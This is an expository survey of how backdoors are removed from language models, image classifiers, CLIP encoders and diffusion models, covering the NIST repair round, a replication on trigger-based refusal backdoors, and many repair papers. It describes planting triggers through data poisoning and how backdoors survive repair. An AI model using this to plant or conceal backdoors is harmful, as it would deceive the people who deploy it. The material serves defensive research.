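NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a round for language models that opened in October 2024. Each team submitted a program that had to repair 21 models the team had never seen. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), fine-tuned on 20,000 instruction prompts. In the backdoored models, the trigger could appear anywhere in a prompt, and NIST aimed for attack success rates of roughly 50%, 80% or 95% before repair. The program had one hour of computing time per model and no access to the 100 prompts NIST would use to test that model. The teams had only two example models to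 practise on, one clean and one backdoored.

Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard with seven entries. Four of them show the range of results.

| Entry | ASR on backdoored models after repair | Average MMLU, all models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest Fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

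After the winning program's repairs, the trigger worked about two times in three. The program that weakened the backdoors most still left the trigger working 41% of the time, and the models it repaired did no better than guessing.

The best entry's score of 0.52 was only about 0.09 higher than a program would get by returning every model unchanged. The averages on the leaderboard imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and nine did not. Such a program would score 0 on the 12 and 1 on the nine, an average of 0.43.

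Results were much better in the image-classification round of June 2024. SRI's activation-correcting system achieved a Fidelity of 0.97 or 0.94 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). For that round, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* gave teams far more example models to learn from than the two in the language-model round. Simple pruning scored 0.52, the same as the best language-model entry. Pruning left much less of the backdoor but badly damaged clean classifiers, while the language-model entry kept most of the models' ability and most of the backdoor.

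### When a low attack success rate is misleading

Fidelity is only as reliable as the ASR used to calculate it, and a language model's ASR depends on what the tester counts as a success. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives a common definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the output is exactly what the attacker specified. This works well for a classifier, which either gives the label "cat" or doesn't, but a language model can do what the attacker wanted in different words. Reese and colleagues describe a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts that had this problem when comparing ways to detect backdoors. With exact matching, every rival method had an ASR of zero on almost every language model, so the team measured how closely the wording overlapped instead.

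Exact matching can also make a failed repair look successful. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor in a language model and used the results for two kinds of repair. One switches off the heads most involved in the backdoor. The other sums those heads' average activations on triggered prompts into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from one layer's activations while the model runs.

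In 2026 an independent researcher repeated both experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researcher fine-tuned each model to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and then applied the repairs. The exact-match results were broadly similar to the originals. The researcher then had another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify the answers to 256 new prompts as good, strange, wrong or refused. "Strange" answers were appropriate but contained irrelevant material or small typing errors.

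Switching off 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered its exact-match attack success rate from almost 100% to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts. In 58 of its 256 answers, it had only changed the apology to some version of "We are sorry", which the exact-match test counted as a failed attack.

Subtracting the backdoor vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 brought the exact-match attack success rate below 5%. But 69.5% of the answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the attacker's sentence without its first two words.

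The researcher proposed a behavioural attack success rate, which measures how far the trigger still reduces the share of good answers:

behavioural rate = 1 − (good answers with the trigger, after repair) / (good answers expected without it)

The expected share matters because even ordinary prompts don't always get good answers from these models. Llama-2 was expected to give good answers to 65.63% of them. With the trigger present and the vector subtracted at the layer where this worked best, it gave good answers to 30.47%. The behavioural rate is 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%, so the trigger still prevented more than half of the expected good answers. For Qwen the figures were 73.83% and 20.70%, which give a rate of 72.0%. Measured by exact matching, the same kind of repair had appeared to remove about 95% of the backdoor from Llama-2 and 75% from Qwen.

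The choice of measure also changed which repair looked best. In Llama-2, exact matching favoured subtracting the vector at layer 20, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers to triggered prompts. That implies a share of good answers of around 3% at layer 20, and a behavioural rate of about 95%.

Switching off heads also harmed the models' answers to clean prompts. Qwen's answers began to get worse with two heads off, when its exact-match ASR was still 99%. The ASR fell to 84% with four heads off and 74% with 32, while the model gave more wrong answers to clean prompts and began refusing harmless requests. In Llama-2, only switching off 32 heads affected the backdoor, and that also damaged clean answers. Neither model had a setting that usefully weakened the backdoor without making the model worse for ordinary users.

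Qwen did slightly better on clean prompts with only one attention head disabled. The researcher suspected, without much confidence, that the low-quality data used to plant the backdoor had made the model worse and that removing the head undid some of the damage. If so, the backdoored model was an unusually low baseline.

This was one person's work on two fairly small models, with one trigger and one planted response, so the percentages may not apply to other backdoors. With 256 prompts, the 53.6% for Llama-2 could easily be off by nine or ten points. The AI judge also makes errors. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand, disagreed with the judge on 24, and after rereading those decided that the judge had been wrong on 13 and the hand label on 11. That gives the judge an accuracy of 95.4%, but the same person produced the labels and settled the disagreements. The behavioural rate also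 compares totals rather than individual prompts, so it can't show when the trigger replaces one bad answer with another. The reworded apologies are firmer evidence, because anyone who reads them can see that the model is still refusing.

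## Repairing an image classifier or an image–text encoder

A defender who has an image classifier's weights and some clean images can repair it in four main ways: pruning the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, training the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger, copying its ordinary behaviour into a fresh network, or fine-tuning it under an extra constraint. Many recent methods combine two of these. Each of the four can bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero on some models, and each reduces clean accuracy in a different way.

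Most tests use small pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday things. The same attacks also recur from paper to paper. BadNets pastes a patch onto the picture, as in the stop-sign experiment, Blend lays a faint second image over the whole picture, and WaNet warps the picture slightly.

### Pruning suspect neurons

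Fine-Pruning, from 2018, was one of the first repairs. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* describes how it works. The defender runs clean images through the model and records how active each neuron is. The least active neurons are suspect because they must serve some purpose other than processing clean images. The defender switches neurons off, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops noticeably, then fine-tunes the model on clean images to recover some of the loss.

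Suppose the last layer before the labels has 512 neurons, and the defender switches them off in that order. The figures below are invented but show the usual pattern.

| Neurons switched off | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 94% | 99% |
| 200 | 93% | 95% |
| 300 | 92% | 40% |
| 350 | 90% | 6% |
| 400 | 81% | 3% |
| 450 | 55% | 2% |

The first 100 neurons do almost nothing, so removing them changes neither score. The backdoor fails once between 200 and 350 neurons have been removed, and clean accuracy falls sharply soon afterwards. An owner who wants an ASR below 10% and will accept a clean accuracy of 89% has to remove about 345 to 355 neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR in the last column and has to decide when to stop from clean accuracy alone. Stopping at the first two-point drop in clean accuracy would leave the trigger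 working 40% of the time.

For some backdoors, no level of pruning removes the backdoor and leaves the model usable. In *MEDIC*, Xu, Tao and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss that pruning usually causes to neurons that serve both clean and triggered images. If the backdoor depends on such neurons, the ASR stays high until pruning has greatly reduced the model's accuracy on clean images.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports a test of Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 classifiers with six kinds of backdoor. The researchers pruned 20% of the neurons and then fine-tuned for 50 passes over the reference data. This lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point on average. The attack success rate fell below 3% for four of the backdoors but stayed at 100% for the BadNets patch.

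Later methods use other criteria to choose what to prune. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning removes the channels whose weights could most amplify a small change in the input, so it needs no images. Both failed badly on some models in the same tests. After channel pruning, one ten-class model with a WaNet backdoor had a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%, the same scores as a model that gives every picture the attacker's label. Adversarial pruning lowered the average clean accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-50, from 92% to 34%. The tests used pruning thresholds fixed in advance, so better-chosen thresholds might have prevented some of this damage.

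Lin and colleagues train a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy falls to about 10%, and record how far each weight moves. The neurons that change most tend to be the ones most involved in the backdoor. Those neurons also contribute to the model's normal performance, so in the original model the researchers zero only the weights within them that changed most in the copy.

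Fine-tuning after pruning can restore the backdoor. In one GTSRB classifier, pruning reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets patch from 100% to 0.3%, but fine-tuning on clean images raised it back to 98.8%.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

A defender who can recover something close to the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse introduced this approach in 2019. The search looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A stamped image is x′ = x(1 − m) + pm, so the picture shows through wherever the mask is zero. For a suspected target label c, the computer adjusts m and p to minimise

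average loss(f(x′), c) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first term is small when the model gives stamped images the label c. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between them. Next, the defender stamps the recovered pattern onto clean images but keeps their correct labels, so a dog with the patch is still labelled a dog. Training on these images together with unstamped ones weakens the link between the pattern and label c.

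The repair is limited by how well the trigger is reconstructed. When Lin and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model with a Blend backdoor, the ASR was 99.92% before and after. Clean accuracy was also identical to two decimal places, so the search had probably flagged nothing and left the model unchanged.

Arazzi and Nocera use the same kind of search in the adapter-based repair described earlier, but they must first identify the class to search for. They fit two small test adapters for each class, one on clean images and one on artificial images generated from the model. A class is a likely target if the model can learn it with an unusually small adjustment that is closely aligned with its existing weights. When an attacker had poisoned 20% of the training images, this method ranked the target class first in 86.7% of models, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse.

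The size of the recovered mask determines the repair. A compact mask probably shows a real patch, so the method trains the adapter to ignore that patch. A mask spread over most of the picture suggests that the search has failed, so the method fine-tunes on clean images instead. The search recovered compact masks in about 71% of the settings.

Results varied greatly, even among models whose target class the method had identified correctly. On GTSRB, the average ASR after repair was 3% for Blend, 7% for BadNets and 18% for WaNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it was 7% for Blend but 46% for BadNets. The standard deviation for BadNets was 43 points, so the trigger almost stopped working in some models but still worked most of the time in others.

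The most damaging mistake is to unlearn classes that the attacker never targeted. Arazzi and Nocera tested this on a model with a BadNets backdoor. Unlearning only the true target class lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 3%, while unlearning all ten classes lowered clean accuracy by 17.4 points and left an ASR of 5%.

This matters most for clean-label attacks, which make the target class hard to find. One such attack, Narcissus, spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture and leaves every label correct. When given the target class, the method reduced the ASR from about 100% to between 0.2% and 8.7% on three convolutional networks (the traditional design for image models) and lowered clean accuracy by two to five points. On a vision transformer, a newer design, it removed the backdoor completely, but clean accuracy fell from 52% to 38%.

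Without that help, the method narrowed the ten classes to a few suspects, which included the true target for three of the four models. The fourth model still had an ASR of 76%. To choose among the suspects, the method unlearns each in turn and keeps the edit that makes the attack fail. A defender who has no triggered images would have to run this check with the reconstructed pattern, which may differ from the real trigger.

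### Copying the model into a fresh network

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, applied this to backdoors in 2021. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images, then trains the original model to imitate that copy. Xu and colleagues point out that NAD's success depends entirely on the first fine-tuning. In Lin and colleagues' results, for example, ordinary fine-tuning left a Blend backdoor with an ASR of 96.1%, and NAD left it with 97.7%.

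MEDIC, a method from Xu and colleagues, instead starts with a blank network that has the same structure as the backdoored one, so each neuron has a counterpart. It trains the new network on a small set of clean images, both to label them correctly and to reproduce the activity of the old network's neurons. A small set is enough because matching thousands of neurons on each image gives the new network far more information than the labels alone.

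A perfect copy would include the backdoor, so MEDIC copies selectively. For each image x, it minimises

sum over neurons i of wᵢ(x) × [(old activityᵢ − new activityᵢ) / σᵢ]²

where σᵢ is the neuron's usual variation and wᵢ(x) is its importance for that image. Importance is the square root of two scores multiplied together: how unusually active the neuron is, and how much its activity affects the answer. A neuron that scores 0.49 for activity but only 0.01 for effect gets a weight of 0.07, while one that scores 0.16 on both gets 0.16. Neurons that serve only the backdoor have little effect on clean images, so the new network is free to ignore them. If a neuron serves both purposes, the new network copies what it does on clean images.

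Across nine kinds of attack, MEDIC reduced the ASR to 8.5% on average, lowered clean accuracy by about 2%, and usually took 15 minutes. Without the importance weights, the average ASR was 36%. The new network learns only from the reference images, so it loses accuracy on anything they don't cover. Xu and colleagues regard a trigger built from ordinary features of two existing classes as the hardest case for MEDIC, because the neurons that respond to it are also important for clean images.

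### Fine-tuning under a constraint

Ordinary fine-tuning is sometimes enough to remove a backdoor. Lin and colleagues used it to lower the attack success rate of a BadNets model from 95% to 1.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. But it barely affected the Blend backdoor. A backdoored model already labels most clean images correctly, so training on more of them changes it little unless a constraint is added.

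Lin and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in the weights. They had noticed that neurons have larger gradients in backdoored models than in clean ones. An older method, I-BAU, searches for small changes to the input that fool the model, treats them as triggers, and trains the model to resist them. In Arazzi and Nocera's tests, I-BAU left the lowest average ASR of the five repairs, 8.3%, but also the lowest clean accuracy.

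*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (November 2025) presents a method for estimating what the trigger does inside the network without reconstructing the trigger. Just before it chooses a label, a classifier reduces each image to a list of numbers called the latent representation. The trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the difference the trigger makes to this list. Since the defender can't measure the TAC without the trigger, the method looks for the smallest change that would have the same effect.

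For each class k, it finds the shortest list s that, when added to the representation of every clean image, makes the model choose k:

minimise ½|s|² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (xᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here xᵢ is the image's representation, and w_k and w_j are the weights that turn it into scores for the two classes. In the simplest case, the representation is two numbers, the scores for "cat" and "dog". A dog picture at (1, 3) needs a shift of (1, −1), with a length of about 1.4, to make the scores equal. Training a backdoor pulls the boundary of the target class towards the other classes. If it moved the picture to (1.5, 2.5), a shift of (0.5, −0.5), half as long, would be enough.

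The defender therefore suspects the class with an unusually short shift. On CIFAR-10, the shortest shift in a clean model was 1.5 standard deviations below the average, while in the backdoored models it was at least 2.3 below. The defender then fine-tunes the model to label each clean image correctly both with and without the suspect class's shift added to its representation. The setting β determines how much weight the shifted version gets.

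The researchers tested the method with reference data equal to 5% of the training set. Before the repair, every backdoor had an ASR of at least 97%. In the table, Trojan uses a small picture of a sunflower as its trigger, the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, and LIRA trains its trigger to be invisible.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | ASR after | GTSRB clean accuracy | ASR after | Tiny ImageNet clean accuracy | ASR after |
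|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% → 92.0% | 10.9% | 95.1% → 94.3% | 6.8% | 62.0% → 56.3% | 0.0% |
| Trojan | 94.0% → 92.0% | 1.0% | 94.4% → 93.4% | 0.5% | 61.6% → 56.7% | 0.0% |
| Blend | 93.3% → 91.8% | 1.7% | 93.9% → 93.4% | 7.1% | 62.3% → 58.0% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 93.4% → 92.4% | 0.5% | 94.0% → 95.6% | 0.0% | 62.4% → 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Input-aware | 93.6% → 92.4% | 0.4% | 94.1% → 94.2% | 0.0% | 62.6% → 61.1% | 2.4% |
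| LIRA | 94.3% → 92.8% | 0.1% | 94.0% → 92.8% | 0.0% | 62.2% → 59.8% | 0.0% |

The visible BadNets patch, the oldest trigger in the table, was the hardest to remove from models trained on CIFAR-10. Removal lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on GTSRB and 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

No repair was best in every test. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model towards weights that tolerate small changes, did slightly better than the TAC method on CIFAR-10, with an average clean accuracy of 92.9% and an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.0%. On GTSRB, however, its average ASR was 34%. SAU reduced the ASR on GTSRB to 0.1% but lowered clean accuracy by about a percentage point more than the TAC method did.

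The amount of reference data mattered more for clean accuracy than for removing the backdoor.

| Reference data, as a share of the training set | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | ASR | GTSRB clean accuracy | ASR | Tiny ImageNet clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 62.2% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 90.6% | 1.0% | 70.2% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% | 58.9% | 0.4% |
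| 10% | 92.6% | 3.0% | 94.3% | 1.7% | 55.1% | 0.0% |

With only 1%, the repair lowered the traffic-sign classifiers' accuracy by 24 points. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the traffic-sign data. The repair's strength may also have contributed, since they set β to 2.0 for GTSRB, against 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet. They chose these values partly by measuring the ASR at different settings, and found that some GTSRB backdoors survived unless β was 2.0. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tune the repair this way, and might do worse than the tables suggest.

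### Pushing the backdoor class away

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, a 2026 conference paper by Yang, Xu and colleagues, applies the constraint to the model's scores. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. A trigger raises the score of the attacker's class above the others. If that score starts much further below the others, the same trigger may not raise it enough.

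Their method first trains a copy of the model to get clean images wrong, much as Lin and colleagues do. The class that the spoiled copy then favours is the suspect. In the main repair, the method penalises any clean image from another class on which the suspect class is too close to winning:

penalty = max(0, suspect score − best other score + 3)

If the suspect class scores 4 and the best other class scores 6, the penalty is 1. It falls to zero once the other class leads by 3. A second penalty keeps the other boundaries stable by applying whenever the correct class does not beat its closest competitor by a set margin.

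During this stage, training ignores the labels of clean images that really belong to the suspect class, so accuracy on that class can fall to the level of random guessing. The method then prunes the connections to the suspect class that changed most and fine-tunes the model on all classes to restore that accuracy. An owner should test the suspect class separately to check that its accuracy has recovered.

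Yang and colleagues report the best average results of the recent methods. With a reference set of 1%, their method cut the average ASR of nine kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. One of the nine, DFST, hides its trigger in the network's internal features. Its ASR stayed above 90% after four of the six rival general-purpose repairs, but the new method reduced it to 0.7%. Ten clean images were enough to reduce the ASR of the BadNets and LIRA backdoors to about 0.5%, although more images preserved clean accuracy better.

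The researchers also tested how much the margin contributes. They used a low learning rate and few clean images, so that ordinary fine-tuning left a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 92.7%. Adding the first penalty with a margin of 1 lowered the ASR to 69.6%, and a margin of 10 lowered it to 4.8%. With the second penalty as well, it was 0.7%. Clean accuracy stayed between 96.2% and 96.4%.

The researchers took their reference images from the test set. This could have inflated the CIFAR-10 accuracy only very slightly, because those images were 1% of the test set and the model already labels about 95% of the set correctly. Across seven kinds of backdoor on ImageNet, the method reduced the average ASR from 94.2% to 0.7% and clean accuracy from 82.5% to 82.3%. These results need more caution because the test seems to have used only 12 classes instead of ImageNet's usual 1,000, which makes the task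 much easier. The published percentages fit a test of 1,200 pictures, with 1,100 of them outside the target class.

The method also works on backdoors that an attacker has designed to stay dormant until the owner compresses the model, either by rounding its weights (quantization) or by pruning them. Owners often compress a classifier to run it on a phone. In one such model, the trigger worked on 0.4% of images before compression and on almost 100% after the owner pruned half the weights. Yang and colleagues' repair lowered the rate after pruning to 1.5%, while an older repair, I-BAU, left it at 76%. An owner who plans to compress a repaired model therefore needs to test the compressed version too.

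### Why the same repair gets different scores

Published results for the same repair can differ greatly. The table shows the average results that two recent papers report for three older repairs. Arazzi and Nocera's accuracy figures are lower than those of Yang and colleagues because they cover four datasets, including the difficult CIFAR-100, while Yang and colleagues' figures cover only CIFAR-10.

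| Repair | ASR, Arazzi and Nocera | Clean accuracy, Arazzi and Nocera | ASR, Yang and colleagues | Clean accuracy, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 33% | 73% | 25% | 89% |
| NAD | 13% | 65% | 23% | 90% |
| I-BAU | 8% | 55% | 16% | 90% |

The differences between the repairs are harder to explain. I-BAU left models 18 points less accurate than Fine-Pruning did in Arazzi and Nocera's tests, but slightly more accurate in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

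The gap is even wider for one attack on one dataset. After Fine-Pruning, the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 was 4% in Yang and colleagues' experiments, 57% in Lin and colleagues' and 100% in the TAC paper's. All three used versions of the same 18-layer network, but not the same trigger. Yang and colleagues used a 3×3-pixel patch, while the TAC researchers used a picture of a sunflower. The papers also differ in how much reference data they allow and probably in how much they prune.

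BackdoorBench, a public benchmark first released in 2022, is meant to reduce this variation by providing standard code for the main attacks and repairs. The TAC researchers used its versions of several rival methods and took others from elsewhere. When they ran the second stage of Lin and colleagues' method, it sharply lowered clean accuracy, so they replaced that stage with ordinary fine-tuning. The altered method left an average ASR of 47% on CIFAR-10. That figure is weak evidence about the original method, but the researchers' difficulty with it shows that a repair that worked for its inventors may not work for others. Even with standard code, owners still have to find the settings that suit their own models.

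### Strong and weak backdoors

Most of these experiments also use heavily poisoned models. Yang and colleagues and the TAC researchers poisoned 10% of the training images, and Arazzi and Nocera usually poisoned 20%. Arazzi and Nocera's method found the target class less often when they poisoned a smaller share. The classes it chose to unlearn included the real target in 96% of CIFAR-10 models at 20% poisoning but only 42% at 1%, even though it unlearned about three classes per model at 1% instead of two.

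In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2023 paper on poisoned image classifiers, Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that an attacker must trade robustness against detectability. Poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to notice, and an owner who notices it can discard the model. If the attacker poisons fewer images, the backdoor is less conspicuous, but a repair can remove it with little loss of accuracy. On this view, researchers overstate the danger of an attack when they judge it only by whether it survives repair or only by whether it escapes detection. An attacker who edits the weights directly faces a less severe trade-off than one who can only poison the data.

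Arazzi and Nocera found some support for this when they attacked their own method. They trained backdoors to look normal to the test adapters, but couldn't make one that was both invisible and impossible to remove. The trigger had to spread over the picture to escape reconstruction, and fine-tuning on clean images could then erase it. One stealthy full-image trigger was harder to deal with because its ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one pass of training to the next. Some passes produced a clean model, but a defender without the trigger would struggle to know when to stop.

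### Repairing a model that was clean all along

Owners rarely know whether their model has a backdoor, so a repair's effect on clean models also matters. Arazzi and Nocera ran their whole procedure on 48 clean classifiers. It wrongly flagged 12 and left the other 36 unchanged. Repairing those 12 lowered their clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, and by 4.7 at worst. Averaged over all 48 models, the loss is about 0.7 points.

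The worst case is low partly because the method rejects any version of the model that has lost more than five points. False alarms were much more common on datasets with few classes. They occurred in ten of the 24 models trained on the two ten-class datasets, but in only two of the 24 trained on GTSRB or CIFAR-100.

Repairing models without first checking them for a backdoor affects the clean ones too. When Arazzi and Nocera applied NAD and I-BAU to clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, the models lost 20 to 31 points of accuracy on average, and one fell below 10% accuracy. These losses may be unusually high. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same two repairs lowered the accuracy of backdoored CIFAR-10 models by only five or six points, though even that is a large loss for a model with no backdoor to remove.

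An owner who checks many models may make many unnecessary repairs because of false alarms. Suppose a company screens 100 downloaded classifiers, five of which have backdoors. If a quarter of the 95 clean ones set off an alarm, about 24 repairs will be unnecessary, compared with at most five that are needed. The company might accept this if each repair lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, but if the loss is 20 points, it would do better to replace the suspect models or look for stronger evidence first.

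In about 30% of Arazzi and Nocera's backdoored models, the two test adapters disagreed about the target, and the method then treated several classes as suspects. When the adapters didn't agree on a clean model, the method left the model unchanged. An owner who doesn't know whether their model is backdoored must choose one response for both cases, and a rule strict enough to spare most clean models will also miss some backdoors.

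The TAC method has a similar safeguard. Before repairing a model, it checks whether any class has an unusually short shift. No class crossed the threshold in the three clean models reported, one per dataset, but that is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Image–text encoders

An image–text encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for pictures and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training on millions of captioned pictures brings the two lists close together when a picture and a caption match. The encoder has no fixed list of labels, so to classify a photograph, the user compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no further training. Zero-shot accuracy takes the place of clean accuracy for these encoders.

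An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the training pictures and giving them captions that name the target. The encoder then places any picture with the trigger near the target's captions. Bansal and colleagues, who presented a repair called *CleanCLIP* in 2023, found that 75 poisoned picture-caption pairs among three million could have a large effect.

CleanCLIP is a form of constrained fine-tuning. The defender trains the model on clean captioned pictures with two goals. The first is the original goal of matching pictures to their captions, which preserves zero-shot ability. The second is to make the encoder give similar lists of numbers to two altered versions of the same picture, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one, and, separately, to two versions of the same caption. This makes the picture network rely more on what the picture shows and less on a link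 between one small pattern and one caption. The backdoor survives if the second goal gets too little weight, and zero-shot accuracy falls if training on a small set of pictures changes the encoder too much.

How well CleanCLIP works depends on how the developer trained the model. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, by Verma and colleagues, describes experiments on encoders trained with three million and six million captioned pictures. Some encoders learned only to match pictures with captions, while others had a stronger objective that added goals like CleanCLIP's second one. The stronger objective improved zero-shot accuracy but made the backdoors harder to remove, and CleanCLIP failed on those models even after extensive tuning. This is probably because the backdoor had formed while the model was already training on goals like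 CleanCLIP's, so more of the same training changed little.

The encoders most worth keeping may be the ones that CleanCLIP repairs least well. Someone who downloads an encoder may also not know which objective its developer trained it with.

Singh, Croce and Hein propose a simpler repair in *Perturb and Recover*. They found that earlier methods for cleaning CLIP models failed against some simple, regular patterns used as BadNets or Blend triggers. Their method pushes the encoder's outputs away from those of the poisoned model while still training it to match pictures with captions. It also works with synthetic pictures and captions, which helps an owner who has no trusted data from the web.

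An owner who needs the encoder for only one task can instead fine-tune the picture network on labelled images for that task, which also removed the backdoor when Bansal and colleagues tried it. However, the result is an ordinary classifier that can no longer sort pictures into arbitrary categories described in words.

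## Repairing an image generator

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They don't assign labels, so a defender can't look for the class that a trigger favours, which is a common step in repairing classifiers. Repairs for diffusion models change how the model removes the noise.

### How a backdoor uses the noise

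To train a diffusion model, a developer mixes random noise into real pictures a little at a time, until only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise at each stage. To draw a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes some of it. The original procedure takes about 1,000 steps, but faster procedures, called samplers, need only about 50. A text-to-image model also uses a prompt at each step.

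The starting noise is a grid of random numbers that average zero. In the first attacks on diffusion models, the attacker adds a pattern r, such as a white square, to this grid, which shifts the average under the pattern away from zero. The attacker then trains the network to carry part of this shift from one step to the next and to finish at a chosen picture. In one example from An and colleagues, the network always turns noise with the square into a pink hat but makes ordinary pictures from ordinary noise.

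*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), which introduced an attack called BadDiffusion, works out the size of the shift at each step. Suppose one noising step keeps a share α of the picture's variance. The matching denoising step in the backdoored model removes the predicted noise as usual, and also removes

(1 − √α)/√α × r

If α is 0.98, this is about 1% of the trigger.

To use such a backdoor, the attacker must control the starting noise or another image given to the model. For example, some diffusion models fill in the missing part of a damaged photograph, and the attacker can put the trigger in it.

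### Elijah: finding the trigger and removing it

An and colleagues presented Elijah in 2023 as the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. It starts by searching for the trigger. The defender adds a candidate pattern τ to random noise ε, runs only the first denoising step, and adjusts τ to minimise

| average of M(ε + τ) − λτ |

where M is the network's noise prediction. On clean noise the predictions average about zero, so a consistent shift in the direction of τ suggests a backdoor. The constant λ sets how much of the shift should remain after one step. The researchers tried values between 0 and 1 on some of their models and chose 0.5. Using only the first step saves a lot of computation, because the defender already knows what pure noise looks like and doesn't have to run the model to produce the input for a later step.

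The defender then makes a frozen copy of the backdoored model, F, and trains the original, M, to minimise the sum of three losses:

1. Removal: the average of | M(ε + τ) − F(ε) |
2. Preservation: the average of | M(ε) − F(ε) |
3. Ordinary training: the average error when M predicts the noise mixed into clean pictures

The removal loss trains the model to respond to triggered noise as the frozen copy responds to clean noise. Suppose one of the network's outputs is 0.2 on clean noise and 0.8 on triggered noise. If the defender only trained the two outputs to match, both could end up at 0.8, and the backdoor would spread to ordinary pictures. The frozen copy fixes the target for triggered noise at 0.2, and the preservation loss keeps the output on clean noise at 0.2.

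These two losses apply only to the first denoising step. The third loss covers all the steps and protects the model's general ability to generate images.

An and colleagues first tried the repair without the third loss. After about 20 updates to the weights, the attacker's trigger no longer produced the target picture. But when they ran the trigger search again on the repaired model, they found a different pattern that did. More updates might have fixed this, but they expected that long training on the first two losses could seriously reduce picture quality. They added the third loss so that they could train for longer with less damage to quality.

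Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the third loss, and it failed here, as it did on some classifiers. When the researchers fine-tuned BadDiffusion models on 10% of the clean training data, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to 100%. With all three losses, the ASR fell to zero within five passes over the same amount of data.

### What Elijah does to picture quality

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The models generated either CIFAR-10 images of objects and animals, at 32×32 pixels, or celebrity faces at up to 256×256. The table gives relative changes from the backdoored model. An ASR change of −1.00 means the trigger stopped working completely, and an FID change of +0.17 means FID, the distance between generated and real pictures, rose by 17%.

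| Attack | Type of model | Pictures | Change in ASR | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Standard diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion | Standard diffusion model | Faces | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| TrojDiff | Standard diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | +0.04 |
| TrojDiff | Same, with a faster sampler | CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | +0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | Score network, an older design | CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | +0.17 |
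| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion model, which works on compressed pictures | Faces | −1.00 | −0.31 |
| VillanDiffusion | Average over 11 fast samplers | CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | +0.17 |
| Average | | | −0.99 | +0.03 |

FID rose by an average of 3% after the repair, but that average depends heavily on the latent diffusion models, whose FID improved by 31%. Without them, the average rise is about 8.5%. With two of the fast samplers, FID rose by 25%. The researchers suggest that some models are larger and harder to repair, and that others are more sensitive to training on a small dataset.

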